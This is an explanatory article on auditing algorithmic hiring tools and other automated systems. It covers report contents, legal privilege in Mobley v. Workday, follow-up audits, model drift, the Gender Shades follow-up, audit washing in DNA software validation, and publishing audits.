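A reader should be able to tell exactly what the auditor tested. In this invented example, a retailer has hired an auditor to examine a tool that ranks CVs:

| Item | What the report states |
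|---|---|
| System and version | CV-ranking tool, version 4.2, in use since January 2026 |
| Scope | Applications for store manager jobs, at the retailer's own cutoff |
| Access and fee | Decision logs and test queries, but not the model's code. The retailer paid $40,000 |
| Data and gaps | 2,000 applications from January to June 2026, 200 of them from people whose sex is unknown |
| Method and criterion | Impact ratio and z-test, with 0.8 chosen as the limit before testing |
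| Results | The tool advanced 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 240 of 800 women (30%), a ratio of 0.75 (z = 4.4) |
| Effect of the gaps | The tool advanced 70 of the 200 unknown applicants, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.89 if the men's rate stays at 40% |
| Limits | No test of race, age or disability, of other jobs, or of whether high scorers do better work |
| Company's objection | The retailer says the men had more management experience. The auditor had no data to check this |

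Gerchick and colleagues would add a section on who at the company reviewed the results, how it decides what to change, and whom to contact. Under *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, auditors would similarly cover how the company controls the risk of disparate impact and decides which harms to reduce first.

An audit report's conclusion matters most, because many people will read nothing else. A good one might read, "Version 4.2 advanced women for store manager jobs at three-quarters of the rate for men. Chance is an unlikely explanation. We did not test other jobs or other protected groups." A bad one might read, "An independent audit has confirmed that the tool is free of bias." No audit could support that claim, because the auditor would have to test every group, job and setting, as well as future versions of the tool.

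Colour coding can overstate an audit's findings as easily as words can. Gerchick and colleagues found a New York audit that relied entirely on test data, yet its green, yellow and red dashboard marked every result green, for "clear".

### Who sees the findings

Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the retailer decides who reads the report. Its managers and lawyers will probably see it, but rejected applicants probably won't. Non-disclosure agreements usually stop hired auditors from publishing. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

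Companies also worry that a written record of a fault will become evidence against them. If the retailer keeps using the tool after reading about the ratio of 0.75, an applicant who sues could use the report to show that managers knew about the fault. Some companies have their lawyers direct the testing so they can claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of court.

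On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data as privileged. According to a 2025 court order in the case, the applicants had argued that privilege covers communications about data but not the underlying facts. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data for the purpose of legal advice and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The judge also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Under this ruling, a vendor can tell customers that it tests for bias and still keep the results from people who say its product discriminated against them.

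The applicants also had trouble getting the data they needed to run their own tests. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because Workday's contract says the customers own that data. Some of those customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records* describes evidence scattered among a vendor, its customers and their lawyers. The judge did order Workday to hand over workforce documents it had prepared for federal agencies, since Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring.

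### Candid testing and the public's need to know

The case for keeping test results confidential under legal privilege is that companies would test less, and some not at all, if every bad result could be used against them. A lawyer also can't give good advice about a tool without knowing its faults.

But legal privilege can also keep findings from the people who could fix the fault. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) advises employers to put legal risk assessments in a separate channel and show them only to those with a "need to know". If that group leaves out the engineers, they may never learn what to fix, while applicants are harmed by a fault that the company has found but not disclosed.

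A reasonable compromise would protect the lawyers' analysis but require companies to disclose basic counts, such as how many people in each group applied and how many the tool advanced. New York City's law already requires this for some hiring tools. A company would struggle to claim privilege over an audit it must publish by law. Voluntary tests may go much deeper, but they are easier to keep secret.

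### Correcting the fault and checking the correction

A company that accepts a finding can respond in several ways, and each needs a different check:

| Response | Example | What a follow-up audit should check |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The retailer lowers the cutoff so that more people advance | Selection rates at the new cutoff, and whether recruiters read the extra applications |
| Retraining | The vendor removes a penalty for career breaks | Whether the gap shrinks for new applicants without growing for another group |
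| Changed use | Recruiters use the tool only to schedule interviews | Logs showing whether recruiters still follow the ranking |
| Withdrawal | The retailer stops using the tool | Whether its replacement does any better |
| Compensation | The retailer reconsiders or pays people it wrongly rejected | Whether it found everyone affected |

The first four help future applicants but not those already rejected. To compensate them, the company needs to have kept its old records and the version of the model that made the decisions.

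Suppose the vendor retrains the tool and a follow-up audit finds that it advances 190 of 500 men (38%) and 170 of 500 women (34%). The ratio has risen from 0.75 to 0.89 and the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, but with so few applicants, the improvement could be due to chance (z is about 1.6). If the follow-up audit had found the same rates among 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the improvement would be statistically significant. The auditor could get a clearer answer by running the old and new versions on the same applications, if the vendor has kept the old one.

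AI systems often change after they are audited. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested language models that decided how much to invest in start-ups, using pitches that differed only in the founder's name and university. A year after the first test, in September 2025, three of the four original models were no longer available in the same way. The fourth, GPT-4.1, received the same prompts under the same model name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four-fifths as large as before.

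That preference persisted in the replacement models. It appeared in all 16 test runs over 13 months, though its size and form varied. It isn't necessarily unlawful discrimination, since an elite degree isn't a protected trait and investors may have good reasons to value one. But it shows that a company can replace an audited model and keep the pattern the auditor found. Facchini recommends auditing again whenever the model changes and recording the exact version behind every answer. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, so an employer that audits once a year could spend months relying on results for a model that no longer exists.

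### Whether audits lead to change

The best-known evidence comes from face-analysis software. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* study named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Their software for classifying faces as male or female made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies received the findings about seven weeks before the public did.

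Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study had not named. The table shows the difference in error rates between the groups with the most and fewest mistakes:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
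| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Public comparison with competitors probably helped, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the study can't show how much the named companies would have improved without being named. They may also have improved on this test without improving on others.

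IBM's follow-up on its own software shows why an outside follow-up is useful. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that most audits are still done only once, so researchers usually can't tell whether the audited company fixed anything. Nobody knows what share of audits lead to a correction.

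Kun argues that accountability must include sanctions. The face-analysis companies faced bad publicity and could lose customers to competitors, but a hospital faces neither pressure when a fault in its model is reported confidentially.

### How an uninformative audit can meet a standard

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* shows how audit washing can happen without anyone lying. Its example is forensic science, where laboratories use software called STRmix to analyse DNA from crime scenes. The software estimates how much more likely the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if they didn't. Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases.

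A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what these tests should cover. The tests are supposed to show which kinds of sample the software can handle, so that laboratories don't use it on others. Judges have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, and in at least one case a judge treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence.

The researchers read five test reports from four laboratories and found that all five could count as compliant, yet no laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but had not said beforehand what error rate would be too high. A New York report described false positives as "not a failure of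 STRmix".

Some of the tests were also easier than real casework. An analyst has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in a sample. In one set of New York tests, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Laboratories in Florida and Maryland avoided this problem by giving the software the correct number, which an analyst working on a real crime wouldn't know.

The standard allowed all this because it required laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong count, without specifying what they had to measure or what result would be unacceptable. A hiring standard could fail in the same way if it required auditors only to "consider" different cutoffs, because one sentence in the report would be enough. Auditors would have to do more if the standard required them to report selection rates at the employer's actual cutoff and judge them against a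 limit set in advance.

The researchers interpreted the standard as permissively as they could, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. Only one of the five reports claimed to comply, and three were older than the standard. Those three could comply anyway, which suggests that the standard required little that laboratories weren't already doing.

### Publishing audits where people can find them

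Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding New York's bias audits and copying their figures into a usable form. One report vanished from its website before they had saved it properly. They recommend that future laws require employers to:

- send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all on one website
- post each new audit at a new address and keep the old ones online
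- use a machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number, its date of first use and the period the data cover
- register an audit before they start using the tool

They also want official guidelines on how an auditor reaches an overall verdict, so that auditors can't invent their own idea of a pass.

Storing the reports should be fairly cheap, since employers already have to produce them. The US government runs a similar collection for audits of organisations that receive federal money. Checking the reports would cost more, and New York's department has already complained that it lacks resources. Writing guidelines for verdicts would be harder, because experts would have to agree on how large a gap is acceptable. Gerchick and colleagues accept that many of their recommendations would be difficult to implement and that adopting them all probably wouldn't make audits effective.

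Submission would have to be compulsory. The researchers found only five STRmix reports in the forensic laboratories' voluntary repository, although they estimate that about 100 exist. Even a compulsory collection could miss audits that an employer abandoned because it disliked the results, unless the employer had to register each audit before it began.

### What an affected person can do with a report

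If a woman whom the retailer rejected finds the report on its tool, she should first check that the report covers the job she applied for and the version of the tool in use at the time. If it does, she can cite the ratio of 0.75 in a complaint to the EEOC or a state agency, or show the report to a lawyer.

The report can't show whether she would have advanced under a fairer tool. If the tool had advanced women at the same rate as men, 80 more of the 560 rejected women, about one in seven, would have advanced. To challenge her own rejection, she needs her score and the information behind it. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind AI systems' claims, makes the same point about hiring tools. A refused borrower can at least start from the lender's stated reasons, and a patient who learns that a hospital uses a risk score can ask a doctor to assess their needs directly.

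The applicant may also run out of time. Under Title VII, she generally has 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency. A yearly audit that covers her application may come out after that deadline.
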